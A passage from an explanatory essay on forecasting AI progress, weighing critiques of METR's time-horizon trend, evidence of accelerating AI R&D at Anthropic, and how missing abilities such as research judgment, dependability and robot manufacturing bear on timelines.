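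In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replies that every exponential trend must flatten eventually, but not necessarily when someone analyzes it. He compares the paper with official solar power forecasts, which predicted year after year that growth would soon level off. He also reproduces a chart in which the next model after the paper lies far above the paper's curve. This refutation is weaker than it looks, because METR's 95% range for the model's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

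The two models in the dispute were expected to diverge from about July 2026. According to Faisal, horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in November. That is strong evidence against the particular curves in the February paper, although an S-curve that flattens later could still be right.

Alexander's default for someone who knows nothing about a trend's causes is a close relative of Laplace's rule. He counts seven years of the AI trend, starting in 2019, and gives it a 2 ÷ (7 + 2), or 22%, chance of ending within two years. The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Ge and colleagues could reply that the technology driving current progress dates only from September 2024, about 20 months before Alexander wrote. With that starting date, the same rule gives a 55% chance.

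Other critics accept the exponential growth but question what the horizons mean. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model that went from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon had therefore improved much less than one that went from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both horizons grew tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship between task length and difficulty will stay regular for tasks longer than any METR had tested.

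ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10% regardless of how doubtful human times were handled. The horizons themselves were less certain and could plausibly be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, an error that size moves the date of any given horizon by only a little over four months.

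### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that progress is not about to level off, based on evidence from inside one of the companies that should be the first to notice a slowdown. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI itself and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

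The public evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR's reading of it.

The measured pace of AI progress can depend on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a steady rate of progress with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos. When unreleased models are included, progress on one of the main measures is about 1.9 times the earlier pace.

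### Which missing abilities still carry weight

The failure of AI-designed evaluations in METR's tests is weak evidence about the next three years. "Not one was useful" is an all-or-nothing score, so there could be a good deal of improvement that it doesn't measure. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from almost nothing to 41% in 13 months, and research judgment might improve as quickly. Suppose someone gives AI a 50% chance of showing good research judgment within three years, and expects the first useful results 13 months before it does. Those results would then be missing today in 64% of the cases where AI shows good judgment within three years. If they would be missing in 95% of the other cases, the failure lowers the estimate only from 50% to 40%.

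Learning on the job is harder to assess. Patel expected a clumsy early version well before a good one, and if he is right, the lack of a good one counts for more as evidence. But developers may automate a job without solving the problem if they can work around it by giving a model longer notes or more practice. Someone forecasting when AI will do a particular job should therefore ask how much of it a person can learn only by being there. That may be fairly little of a tax preparer's job but most of a family business manager's.

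Dependability takes longer to prove in some kinds of work than in others. Showing with 95% confidence that an AI makes a serious mistake in fewer than 1% of jobs takes about 300 jobs without one. That may take an afternoon if a computer can check the results, but if only an audit two years later would reveal mistakes, it takes at least two years, however fast the model is. Anyone who expects companies to hand over such work completely by 2028 must therefore assume that the trial is already under way, as it was for years with driverless taxis.

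Arguments from missing abilities are strongest for large-scale physical work. For robots to do most of the housework in most American homes by 2029, manufacturers would have to build tens of millions of them, and nobody makes robots that can do most housework in anything like those numbers. Factories, suppliers and repair services take years to set up and are hard to hide. A breakthrough in robot control next month would make the robots possible much sooner, but manufacturers would still need time to build the factories.
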